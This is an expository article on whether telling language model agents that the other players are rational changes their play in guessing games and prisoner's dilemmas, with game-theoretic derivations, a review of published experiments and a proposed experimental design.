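# Telling language model agents that other players are rational: effects on strategic play

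## Games, rational players and language model agents

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and language models now make such decisions. A language model agent is a program that sends a situation to a large language model as text and carries out the action the model returns. Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, list trading, supply chains and negotiation among the settings where such agents have to anticipate one another. Whoever builds an agent writes its standing instructions, and can include a rationality instruction, a sentence telling the agent to treat the others it meets as rational players.

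In one game, eleven players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Suppose two of the players are copies of one model with the same settings. The plain copy gets only the rules, while the instructed copy also gets the line "The other players are rational." The plain copy might answer 33 because random guesses average 50. The instructed copy might answer 0, which is where the reasoning of perfectly rational players ends up, or it might stop at 22, two thirds of 33. It might also answer 33 and use the word "rational" repeatedly in its explanation. How good each answer is depends on the other nine players, who may not be rational.

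A line telling a model that the other players are rational could change how it predicts they will play, and its own move might or might not follow from that prediction. A further question is how a group behaves when a developer gives the same line to every agent in it.

### How a language model becomes a player

A language model only continues text, so an experimenter has to turn the game into text and the reply back into a move. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, print the full prompt they used for one repeated game. They begin with a two-sentence system prompt (standing instructions that come before the task) in which they ask for choices that seem reasonable. They then give the number of rounds, the two possible moves (the letters C and D), the points for each combination, and the goal of maximising the total score. The prompt ends with a list of the model's own past moves and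 a list of the other player's. The model writes a reason of under 100 words and a single letter in a fixed format, and a script extracts the letter. For the next round the experimenters add one entry to each list and send everything again, since the model has no other record of the game.

In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) have the model reason step by step and then submit a number through a software tool. Their system prompt opens with "You are a rational game-theory player." This sentence describes only the model and leaves open how anyone else plays, so it is not a rationality instruction, though it could easily be mistaken for one. Zhang and Sarkar use a separate opponent description, a passage on who the other players are or how well they reason, to tell the model what to assume about them.

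There is also chance in the reply. At each step the model gives a score *z* to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software draws one with probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). *T* is the sampling temperature. Near zero, the likeliest token almost always wins; higher values spread the draws out. Zhang and Sarkar set it to 0.2 and Jung and colleagues to 0.6. Because of the draws, a single answer is weak evidence of what a model tends to do. Kader and Lee therefore asked each model for 100 independent answers, much as a laboratory would recruit 100 subjects, at a temperature of 0.5. They repeated the exercise at 0.25 and 0.75 and found little effect on the depth of reasoning. (A hundred draws from one model are still not much like a hundred people, since every draw comes from the same weights.)

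Researchers can identify a model's "belief" about the other players by looking for a prediction in its written reasoning, or by working backwards from its move to the prediction that would justify that move. Because the written reasoning may not describe the computation that produced the move, Zhang and Sarkar test only whether the reasoning and the move agree.

Small differences in wording make results hard to compare. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses two prompts for the same guessing game. The plain prompt asks the model to reflect on the rules and the history. The step-by-step prompt also asks how the other players will adjust their guesses, which directs the model towards their reasoning even without saying that they are rational. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026)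 describes a more careful design, in which the game stays fixed for ten rounds while the experimenters vary the persona, the framing of the instructions and the format of the memory, with 30 simulations per condition. A clean test of a rationality instruction would similarly add that one line and keep the rest of the prompt the same.

### Two games and the terms they need

A game, in the formal sense, consists of players, a set of moves for each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of moves. The payoff is a number for how much the player values the outcome. Milinski (2026), in *Economic Games*, calls the prisoner's dilemma the simplest economic game. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). With the payoffs that Jung and colleagues use, it looks like this, the row player's points coming first:

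| | Other plays C | Other plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player chooses D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the move that earns a player the most, given what it expects the others to do. If the other player cooperates, the best response is to defect, for 5 points instead of 3. If the other defects, the best response is still to defect, for 1 point instead of 0. Cooperation is therefore a strictly dominated move, because another move earns more whatever the others do. This holds even when a player is unsure what the other will do. If the other player cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating earns 3*q* on average, and defecting earns 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 4*q* + 1, which is larger for every *q* from 0 to 1. Jung and colleagues print a reasoning trace in which the model Qwen3-8B makes this calculation in the third round of thirty. The calculation is correct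 for a single round, but it leaves out any effect that the current move has on the other player's later moves.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player that switches to cooperation lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, because a player that switches to defection raises its payoff from 3 to 5. The dilemma is that both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each, to mutual defection, which gives them 1 each.

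In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction *p* of the average wins. Tied winners split the prize. Economists also call it the *p*-beauty contest, after a passage in which John Maynard Keynes compared investors to newspaper readers trying to pick the face that other readers will, on average, prefer. For any *p* below 1, the only equilibrium is for everybody to choose 0. Nagel (1995) gives the argument in a footnote to *Unraveling in Guessing Games*. If any players chose positive numbers, the target would be below the highest number, so a player who chose that number could improve its chances by going lower. Those choices therefore could not be an equilibrium.

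In the guessing game with two players and a fraction of two thirds, the lower number always wins. If the guesses are 20 and 60, the average is 40, the target is 26.7, and 20 is closer. A guess of 0 therefore never loses, and a player can choose it without any view about its opponent. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt for this two-player version, with a human opponent, 100 points for the winner and 50 each for a tie. A model's answer of 0 could come from an assumption that its opponent is brilliant, or just from the fact that low numbers win. To learn about beliefs, an experimenter needs a larger group, such as the eleven players in Kader and Lee's main version.

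### Rational players and their goals

In game theory, a rational player has preferences over outcomes, forms beliefs about what the others will do, and picks a best response to those beliefs. The preferences can be about anything. *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, calls an agent "self-interested" if it has its own ranking of states of the world and acts on it, even if it also cares about others. The outcomes a player cares about can include money, winning or feeling guilty, the last of which is an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*.

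The usual prediction that both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma needs two assumptions, that the players are rational and that each wants only its own points. A rational player could instead value the other's points exactly as much as its own, so that its payoff is the sum of the two numbers in each cell. Against a cooperator, this player gets 6 from cooperating and 5 from defecting. Against a defector, it gets 5 from cooperating and 2 from defecting. Cooperation strictly dominates, so the player cooperates every time.

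Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, vary the players' goals by giving each model a persona that the other player cannot see. A neutral player maximises its own payoff, a benevolent one avoids taking advantage of others, and a deceptive one misleads them for its own benefit. Any of the three could pursue its goal well or badly, so an agent told that its opponent is rational would still not know which persona it faces.

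Knowing that the other players are rational is also less informative than it sounds, because their moves still depend on what they believe. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, describe the regress that results. If Ann's payoff depends on what Bob does, she needs a belief about his move. If she thinks he is rational, his move depends on his beliefs about her, so she needs beliefs about those, and about what he believes she believes, and so on. Game theorists usually close off the regress by assuming common knowledge of rationality: all players are rational (*E*), every player knows *E* (written K(*E*)), every player knows K(*E*) (written K(K(*E*))), and so on without end.

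Telling a model that "the other players are rational" gives it only the first of the infinitely many statements that make up common knowledge of rationality. In the guessing game, where full common knowledge leads to 0, a player's choice depends on how many of these statements the player reasons through. Even full common knowledge does not always determine what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains that common belief in rationality guarantees that players avoid moves ruled out by repeated elimination of strictly dominated moves, but not that they reach a Nash equilibrium. For example, two people who want to meet and have two equally good places to do it can be certain of each other's rationality and still go to different places.

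### Level-k reasoning

Level-k reasoning replaces the infinite list with a finite number of steps. A level-0 player does not think about the other players. A level-1 player best responds to the belief that everyone else is at level 0, a level-2 player best responds to the belief that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. Every player from level 1 up is rational in the sense above, since it best responds to its belief about the others, but that belief can be wrong.

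In the guessing game, researchers usually let level 0 stand for a random pick, which averages 50. Each further level multiplies by *p*, so the level-k guess is 50 × *p*^k. For a fraction of two thirds the ladder runs:

- level 0: 50
- level 1: 33.3
- level 2: 22.2
- level 3: 14.8

It goes on through 9.9 and 6.6 and gets as close to 0 as one likes without reaching it.

These numbers are partly a convention. A player's own guess is part of the average, so with ten opponents at 50 the guess that exactly hits the target is about 32.3, a little under 33.3. The prize goes to whoever is nearest, so any guess between roughly 12.1 and 50 wins against those ten opponents. Kader and Lee therefore use the term "best guess" when there is no unique best response. An answer of 22 is good evidence of two steps of reasoning only if we assume the player was aiming for the target.

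In the closely related cognitive hierarchy model, a player expects a mixture of all the lower types instead of just the one below. The mixture comes from a Poisson distribution whose mean, τ, is the average number of reasoning steps in the population. In Kader and Lee's example τ is 1.5, and a player who reasons two steps expects 40% of the others to be at step 0 and 60% at step 1. The player therefore expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two thirds of that, 26.7. A player who expected everyone else to be at step 1 would guess 22.2.

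In the prisoner's dilemma, every player from level 1 up defects, so defection doesn't show how many steps of reasoning a player took. Zhang and Sarkar therefore require that in any game meant to measure depth of reasoning, each level in the tested range must lead to a different move.

People do not play the guessing game at its equilibrium, at least not at first. Nagel ran four sessions in which the target was two thirds of the average guess, each with 15 to 18 people and a prize of about $13 a round. First-round guesses averaged 36.73, and nobody chose 0. Close to half of the guesses were around the first or second step of the ladder. Guesses fell towards 0 over the later rounds, with every result shown on a blackboard. Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*, repeat the old observation that it can be rational to leave the equilibrium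 when an opponent is not rational. This fits Nagel's first round well, because two thirds of the average guess was about 24.5 and a player who trusted in everyone's perfect rationality and chose 0 would have lost.

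## What the instruction can mean and what each meaning predicts

The word "rational" has several meanings, so how much the sentence "The other players are rational" implies about them depends on how the model reads it.

### Five messages that prompts run together

Game theory itself encourages the mixing. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, list among the field's basic assumptions that every player aims to maximise its payoff, and that the players have common knowledge of the game and of each other's rationality. A model that learned the word from such texts may take one short sentence as a cue for the whole package. It helps to keep five messages apart:

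- *You are rational.* This concerns the model alone. It should choose a best response to whatever it expects, and it learns nothing about what to expect.
- *The others are rational.* This is the rationality instruction. The others choose best responses to their own beliefs, whatever those are.
- *Rationality is common knowledge.* This adds all the further layers of knowledge about each other's rationality.
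- *The others are selfish.* This concerns what they want. A selfish player can still play badly.
- *The others reason as you do.* This concerns resemblance, and it would be true of two equally careless players.

The difference between "rational" and "selfish" also matters in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. A rational responder who cares only about its own points accepts an offer of 1. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) notes that people often reject offers below about 30% of the pot. Economists explain this by adding a fairness term to the responder's payoff. A responder with this term can rationally reject an offer of 1, so a proposer who knows only that the responder is rational has no grounds for keeping 99 points.

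The table gives the predictions for three games. The first three rows assume that all players want only their own points or the prize and know this about each other.

| Message | Guessing game, large group, two thirds | One-shot dilemma | Ten-round dilemma, known end |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are rational | 66.7 or less | defect | defect in round 10 |
| You and the others are rational | 44.4 or less | defect | defect in rounds 9 and 10 |
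| Rationality is common knowledge | 0 | defect | defect in every round |
| The others are selfish (nothing more) | no change | no change | no change |
| The others reason as you do | any number, if all choose alike | cooperate, on one reading | cooperate, on one reading |

### Ceilings in the guessing game

Suppose the group is so large that one player's guess hardly moves the average. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target, two thirds of the average, cannot exceed 66.7. A guess of 80 is then always further from the target than a guess of 66.7. In Apt and Simon's terms, 66.7 weakly dominates 80, meaning it never does worse, whatever the others choose, and sometimes does better. The same reasoning applies to every guess above 66.7, so a rational player guesses 66.7 or lower.

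A player who is certain that everybody else will choose 100 wins with 80 just as surely as with 66.7, so 80 is a best response to that odd belief even though it is weakly dominated. The ceiling of 66.7 holds for a rational player who also avoids weakly dominated moves.

A player who also believes the others are rational expects none of them to guess above 66.7, so the target is at most two thirds of that, or 44.4. If the player believes the others have made this same inference, the ceiling falls to 29.6. After *n* steps the ceiling is 100 × (2/3)^*n*, which is 13.2 after five steps and still slightly above 1 after eleven. Only unlimited repetition, which common knowledge of rationality permits, leaves 0 as the one possible guess.

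These ceilings are easy to confuse with the level-k guesses of 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) attributes those guesses to the iterated elimination of dominated strategies, but elimination gives 66.7, 44.4 and 29.6. A player reaches 33.3 only by also assuming that the others' guesses average 50.

In the eleven-player example, the plain copy of the model answered 33, which is already below 44.4. The instructed copy can believe its extra sentence completely, reason without a mistake, and answer 33 again, because the sentence, read literally, rules out only the guesses between 44.4 and 66.7. Some models do start in that range. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, found that copies of GPT-3.5 chose 50 or close to it in the first round, so a copy that took in the instruction and drew the inference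 would have to guess lower.

A drop in a model's guess from 33 to 22 would still be a sensible response. The model might first expect the others' guesses to be spread evenly from 0 to 100 and then, after reading the instruction, from 0 to 66.7. The average it expects would fall from 50 to 33.3, and its own guess would fall to 22.2. The instruction doesn't imply an even spread, though, so another model could assume a different distribution over the same range. To answer 0, a model must have assumed without being told that the players' rationality is common knowledge, or else recalled the textbook solution.

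### Games in which the belief should change nothing

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns more than cooperating, and believing that the other player is rational can change only how much more. If that belief lowers the estimated chance that the other player cooperates from a half to 0, the advantage of defecting shrinks from 1.5 points to 1. A model that maximizes only its own points should defect with or without the instruction.

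In the two-player guessing game, 0 is only weakly dominant, since other numbers can do equally well against particular opponents. If the opponent is rational and so chooses 0, no other number does as well. But a player who has noticed that the lower number always wins can choose 0 without being told that the opponent is rational. According to *Strategizing with AI* (2025), all the models in its experiments failed to identify the dominant strategy. A model that has missed it might improve its answer after reading the instruction simply because it began with a mistake.

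Rivals' rationality is also irrelevant in a second-price auction where each bidder knows what the item is worth to it. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding above the item's value changes the result only when a rival has bid more than that value, and the bidder then wins at a loss. Bidding below it can only make the bidder miss a profitable purchase. Bidding the true value is therefore best whatever the rivals do.

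*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) points out that the guessing game, by contrast, has no dominant strategy with more than two players, so beliefs about the others matter. Games with a dominant move are still useful as controls. If a model defects more in a one-shot dilemma after reading that its opponent is rational, the literal meaning of the sentence cannot be the reason. The word "rational" may have prompted the textbook answer, or the model may have taken it as a hint to be selfish.

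### The repeated dilemma

Repetition gives players a reason to cooperate, because a player who defects today can lose the other player's cooperation tomorrow. A known last round undermines this reason, through an argument game theorists call backward induction. Suppose there are ten rounds. Nothing follows round 10, so both players defect, as they would in a one-shot dilemma. Nothing that happens in round 9 can change that, so a player gains by defecting in round 9 as well. The same reasoning applies to round 8 and each earlier round, back to round 1.

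Each step back from the last round requires one more layer of belief. To defect in round 10, a player only needs to be rational itself. To defect in round 9, it must also believe that the other player will defect in round 10 whatever happens, which follows if the other is rational and wants only its own points. To defect in round 8, it must believe that the other has made this inference too. Defection in all ten rounds requires nine layers of belief about the other player. On a literal reading, the rationality instruction supplies one layer, so players should start defecting by round 9, but the instruction doesn't determine what they do in rounds 1 to 8.

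The argument also requires each player to keep believing that the other is rational, but a player may start to doubt the sentence in its prompt if the other cooperates in a round where the argument predicts defection. Wright and Leyton-Brown cite Robert Aumann's 1995 theorem that backward induction is the only behaviour compatible with common knowledge of rationality. The theorem covers games in which players take turns and see every earlier move. It does not apply directly to the repeated dilemma, where players move simultaneously within each round, and the argument relies on defection being dominant in the last round.

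Some models appear to take only the first step of backward reasoning. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) describes Gemini 3 Pro cooperating through round 9 of a ten-round dilemma and defecting in round 10. A rational player would do the same if it expected the other to keep returning cooperation until the end. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly found that strategies labelled "Selfish" almost always defected in the final round, on the reasoning that there was no later cooperation left to encourage. Not all models do this. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models in a public goods game, where players decide how much to put into a shared pot. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but they did not cut their contributions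 in the last round even when the prompt made clear which round was last. The instruction would have no backward reasoning to extend in a model that plays this way.

With no known end, the argument has no last round to start from. Let δ be the continuation weight, the weight a player puts on the next round relative to the current one. It can stand for the probability that there is a next round. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, and then defect forever. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who keeps cooperating expects

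3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good as defection when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. At δ = 0.9, cooperation earns 30 points and defection earns 14. At δ = 0.25, cooperation earns 4 and defection about 5.3, so the threat of permanent punishment is too weak to deter defection. The threat is credible because once both players are defecting forever, neither gains by being the only one to cooperate.

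Models' written reasons follow the same logic, at least loosely. In the tournaments of *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), models linked long horizons to building trust and a high chance of termination to defection. The study calls this defection "rational", which is correct for a short horizon, but cooperation can be just as rational when the horizon is long.

### Rationality does not choose among equilibria

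Cooperation can be an equilibrium when the continuation weight δ is 0.5 or more, but it is not the only one. Mutual defection in every round is an equilibrium for any δ, since neither player gains by cooperating alone. Many patterns in between are also equilibria when δ is high enough. So an agent that knows its opponent is rational still does not know which equilibrium the opponent expects.

Coordination games have the same problem even when played only once. In a stag hunt, two players each choose between stag and hare. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both hunt stag. A player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Stag is therefore a best response only if the probability *q* that the other player hunts stag is at least 0.75 (4*q* ≥ 3). Both players would prefer that they both hunt stag, but a rational player who suspects that the other has doubts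 chooses hare, and the other, equally rational, may have doubts for the same reason. Telling each player that the other is rational doesn't determine which they choose, because it leaves *q* unchanged.

*Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (Halpern and Moses, 2018) sets out two further conditions needed for common knowledge of rationality to yield a Nash equilibrium. The players must have a common prior, meaning that they start from the same probabilities for every combination of strategies. A player's beliefs about the others must also not depend on which strategy that player is about to use. If only the second condition fails, the result is a correlated equilibrium. For example, when two drivers meet at a traffic light, the one who is about to go expects the other to stop. If the players need not share a prior, the only guarantee is that each does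 the best it can given beliefs consistent with everyone's rationality, and those beliefs may be mistaken.

In an earlier paper, Halpern and Moses, in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs*, derive all three kinds of play from a single rule. The rule is to follow a strategy if you believe you are about to follow it and believe no other would do better. What differs from case to case is the players' beliefs. The rationality instruction tells a model that the others follow the rule, but provides none of the shared beliefs that would make its prediction about them definite. Those would have to come from the history of play, from a convention, or from the rest of the prompt. (The message that others reason as the model does works on the second condition, because the model's own choice then becomes evidence about theirs.)

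### How far wording alone moves play

An experimenter has to know how much play changes with wording alone before attributing a change to a sentence's meaning. Huang and colleagues ran a benchmark of eight games with five versions of the prompt. GPT-4o's score on the guessing game stayed between 91.6 and 94.9 out of 100. On Battle Royale, in which players take turns shooting at each other until one is left, its score ranged from 10.0 to 89.5. Part of that range is chance, since five repeats of one prompt gave scores from 50.0 to 89.5. In another game, players separately decide whether to visit a bar that is enjoyable only if no more than 60% of them go. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's score in that game was 21.0 across the five wordings and 22.1 across the five repeats, so the wordings had no visible effect beyond the noise. With that much noise, comparing two prompts on one run each could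 not have shown whether the wording mattered.

Descriptions of the model's own character have a more consistent effect. A survey, *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (2023), reports that agents with competitive or self-interested personas cooperated less and that altruistic ones cooperated more. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* reports the same pattern for "Selfish" and "Collective" strategies, except in a game about a shared resource. There, Claude's selfish strategies cooperated more in the later rounds, probably because they had depleted the stock earlier and needed it to recover. None of these prompts describes the other players, but the results show what could happen if a model read "rational" as a trait to adopt.

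Models given the same prompt also differ widely in how often they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, the cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Experimenters therefore have to compare each model's play with and without the instruction. An instruction could hardly lower GPT-5 Nano's 1.5% rate, so finding no decrease for that model would be uninformative.

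The instruction's effect is also harder to interpret in familiar games, because models may recall the solution. *Game-theoretic LLM* (2024) reports that models reached mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma much more often with the classic payoffs than with either of two altered sets that had the same equilibrium. Zhang and Sarkar cite two studies from 2026 that point the same way. In one, performance dropped dramatically when randomly generated payoff tables replaced named games. In the other, models kept to the familiar strategy after new payoffs had moved the equilibrium. Teo, in his paper on divergent minds, argues that models retrieve the solutions of well-known games from their training text instead of working them out. If he is right, the word "rational" could prompt a model to retrieve a solution, and it might answer 0 without forming any view of the other players.

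### An experiment that would isolate the instruction

In *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games*, Zhu (2025) writes an agent's play as a probability distribution over moves that depends on its information *I*, its prompt *x* and its underlying model θ. The effect of the instruction is the difference between the distribution for *x* and the distribution for *x* with the instruction added, while *I* and θ stay fixed. Zhu's agents choose the prompt that earns them the most against the others' actual play. This is the practical test for a developer, and it can favour a different prompt from the one that brings play closest to equilibrium.

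A suitable experiment would separately vary whether the prompt calls the model rational and whether it calls the other players rational. The prompt would include either "You are a rational player" or the neutral "You are a registered player", and either "The other players are rational" or the neutral "The other players are ready". All four combinations have the same number of words, so a difference between them cannot come from length. If calling the model rational lowers guesses as much as calling the others rational, the model is probably responding to the word "rational" itself. Separate conditions could then explicitly state common knowledge, selfishness and similarity.

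The experimenter would also ask the model to predict the average. Because that question might itself prompt the model to consider the other players, it should come before the move in some trials, after it in others, and be left out of the rest. Asking directly is safer than looking for beliefs in the written reasoning. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, two models labelled a sample of 3,195 explanations. Allowing for chance, they agreed well on whether an explanation considered the game's horizon but less well on whether it modelled the opponent, because they used different thresholds. The experimenter can use the predicted average to check whether the belief changed and whether the guess was a good response to it, much as Zhang and Sarkar score the two separately. If the guess falls but the predicted average doesn't change, that would suggest the model is recalling the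 textbook solution.

Disguising the game makes such recall easier to catch. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) describes guessing games with reworded rules for this purpose. Changing the numbers makes recall easier still to catch. If the target is half the average plus 20, with guesses still between 0 and 100, it must lie between 20 and 70. If everyone guesses within that range, the target lies between 30 and 55. The next step narrows it to between 35 and 47.5, and further steps close in on 40. A model that answers 0 has mistaken this game for the standard version, where the target is half the average and the same reasoning leads to 0.

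Experiments should also vary the actual opponents, because the equilibrium guess can lose, as 0 would have in Nagel's first round. In a one-shot game, the model's guess cannot depend on who its opponents really are, so the experimenter can collect the guesses once and score them against equilibrium players, random players or people. Over several rounds, the model's guesses can depend on its opponents' earlier moves, so each kind of opponent needs its own trials.

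If a model makes a move about half the time, such an experiment would need roughly 390 independent answers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference between two conditions. With only 100 answers per condition, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 percentage points.

There seems to be no published experiment with this design, or with a simpler one that adds only the sentence about the other players, but two studies come close.

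Guo, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *Economics Arena for Large Language Models*, tested nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in single-round guessing games and second-price auctions. In one setting the models played each other. In another, each model played four hard-coded rational agents, and its prompt said that its opponents were rational. Every model still deviated from equilibrium in the guessing game, though Claude 2 and GPT-4 came closest. The researchers conclude that the models are not maximally rational, but the instruction alone does not justify this conclusion, because a rational player who knows only that the others are rational can guess anything up to 44.4 on a scale of 100. Comparing the two settings does not show the effect of the instruction either, because the opponents changed along with the prompt, and the researchers discuss payoffs for the first setting but distance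 from equilibrium for the second. They also did not vary what the prompt said about the model's own rationality. All nine models are now several generations old.

Huang and colleagues varied what they told GPT-4o about the other players in a repeated guessing game. When told that the others were smart and would always choose 0, GPT-4o chose 0 from the first round. When told only that they were smart, it began above 0 and reached 0 within a few rounds. This difference fits the derivation above, since "smart" alone does not imply 0. The later fall is harder to interpret, because GPT-4o may well have converged without being told that the others were smart. It also scored about 94 out of 100 in the benchmark's ordinary runs of this game, where low guesses earn high scores, and the experiment had no condition without a description. A model also might not treat "smart" and "rational" alike.

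The level-k study by Zhang and Sarkar, from August 2026, is more recent and more carefully controlled, but it has a different purpose. It uses the same system prompt, which includes the sentence "You are a rational game-theory player", for every game, condition and model, so measuring that sentence's effect on the models' play would require a second set of trials without it.

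## One-shot guessing games with described opponents

Researchers have tested other descriptions of opponents much more often than the word "rational". Most of these descriptions identify the other players as, for example, students, economists or AI systems, and leave the model to infer how well those players reason. The most varied experiment of this kind is in *Strategizing with AI*, where Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues had language models play guessing games that economists had already run with people.

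### Sixteen scenarios from human experiments

Alekseenko and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, all released in 2024 or 2025. They took 16 scenarios from five papers on human players and collected 50 answers from each model in each scenario, 4,000 in total. Every answer came from a separate query at a temperature of 1. The researchers used one prompt template and changed only the rules (the number of players, the fraction, and whether it applied to the average, median or maximum) and a phrase describing the opponents. The template mentioned a winner but no prize.

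Two of the scenarios have 24 players and a target of half the average. In one, the opponents have high scores on the cognitive reflection test, a short quiz in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. In the other, they have low scores. Claude Sonnet 4 guessed 5.36 on average against the high scorers and 21.00 against the low scorers. Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 0.12 and 16.58. GPT-4o mini's average guesses differed much less, at 16.02 and 19.36. Claude's guesses would hit the target if the high scorers averaged about 11 and the low scorers about 42.

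The models clearly use the description of their opponents. The researchers compared five pairs of scenarios with the same rules but different opponents. In every pair, every model guessed lower against the group that research on humans associates with lower guesses (25 of 25 comparisons).

The models also infer more from the description than they need to. With a fraction of one half, a player who believes others are rational can guess anything up to 25, by the same argument that gives 44.4 for two thirds. All the averages above are below 25, including those against low scorers. A model that drops from 21 to 5 is therefore also assuming something about how far clever people carry the reasoning.

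The researchers then checked whether the effect depended on their wording by rewriting the prompt with synonyms and by disguising the game as a TV show challenge, in which each contestant has 100 stones and secretly decides how many to put into a pot. The table gives the average guess in the scenarios with a fraction of one half, first against high scorers and then against low scorers.

| Model | Original wording | Synonyms | TV show |
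|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.36 / 21.00 | 2.70 / 14.92 | 3.94 / 17.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.12 / 16.58 | 0.00 / 19.38 | 0.00 / 16.48 |
| GPT-4o | 9.40 / 22.76 | 10.88 / 23.06 | 13.64 / 24.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.02 / 19.36 | 25.18 / 25.72 | 23.18 / 23.54 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 / 12.60 | 3.50 / 21.28 | 0.44 / 8.10 |

The contrast survives both changes for four of the models. It practically disappears for GPT-4o mini, and the synonyms slightly reverse it when the fraction is two thirds (31.76 against high scorers, 30.74 against low scorers). So a small model's response to an opponent description may depend on one phrasing.

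With the game disguised, Llama answered 0 every time in 10 of the 16 scenarios. This is odd, because if Llama had been reciting the solution to a famous game, hiding the game should have raised its guesses. Llama may have recognized the game anyway, since the goal was still to choose the number closest to a fraction of the average. Or it may have treated putting stones into a pot as giving something up, which would make 0 attractive for a reason unrelated to the opponents.

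Small differences in the description also affected the models' guesses. In two scenarios with 18 players, a fraction of two thirds and undergraduate opponents, Llama averaged 2.80 against "undergraduate students of various faculties" and 15.94 against first-year students. Gemini's average rose from 14.86 to 23.32. At least in the two-player version, the description of the first-years added that they had no formal training in game theory, which may account for much of the rise. Among the human groups, the first-years averaged lower than the students of various faculties, at 29.31 compared with 36.73.

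Another scenario has three players, a fraction of 0.7, and opponents described as feeling neither anger nor sadness. Although this description doesn't indicate how well the opponents reason, Gemini's guesses averaged 0.04 and Llama's 0.02, while GPT-4o mini's averaged 29.78. Gemini and Llama seem to assume nearly perfect opponents unless the description implies some limitation, at least with this wording. With the synonyms, Gemini's average stayed below 1, but Llama's rose to 13.06. Gemini's guesses in this game are already so low that a rationality instruction could hardly reduce them.

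### The model's own skills

The template has a feature that makes all these results harder to interpret. After describing the opponents, it adds that "you possess the same skills, knowledge, level of intelligence, education". The researchers wanted the model to stand in for one of the human participants, who had been students among students or economists among economists. But this means that the model's own supposed ability changes whenever the opponents' does. Claude may guess 5.36 because it expects clever opponents to guess low, or because it is playing the part of a clever person. (It may also reason that equally able players will choose alike.)

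The human research doesn't help distinguish between these explanations. The original study of cognitive reflection compared players by their own scores, not their opponents', and found that high scorers chose lower numbers. A model that had learned this pattern could reproduce it without predicting what the opponents would choose.

In a third check, Alekseenko and colleagues explicitly told the model that it too had a high or low score. They concluded that the results were broadly stable, and against high scorers the averages did stay about the same. Against low scorers, however, with a fraction of one half, Gemini's average rose from 16.58 to 23.82 and Llama's from 12.60 to 24.84. With 50 answers and the spread in the original runs, each average has a standard error of about 1 point or less, so these rises are too large to be chance. The opponents were the same as before, which suggests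 that at least these two models partly act out the character the prompt gives them. Separating the effect of that character from the effect of the opponents would require a clever player among careless opponents, or the reverse, and none of the 16 scenarios has this mixture.

Kim's experiment in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* avoids the problem by changing only a label. He gave 28 models the guessing game with a fraction of two thirds and told them either that they were playing against humans or that they were playing against "other AI models". Each model answered 50 times under each label. Claude Sonnet 4's median guess was 20 against humans and 9 against AI models. GPT-4o's fell from 22 to 15, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 21 to 0. In 23 of the 28 models the guess was reliably lower against AI models. Kim left two of these out of his main group because of their answers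 under a third label, and across the remaining 21 the typical median fell from 20 to 0. (The other five models showed no reliable difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, answered 50 under both labels.)

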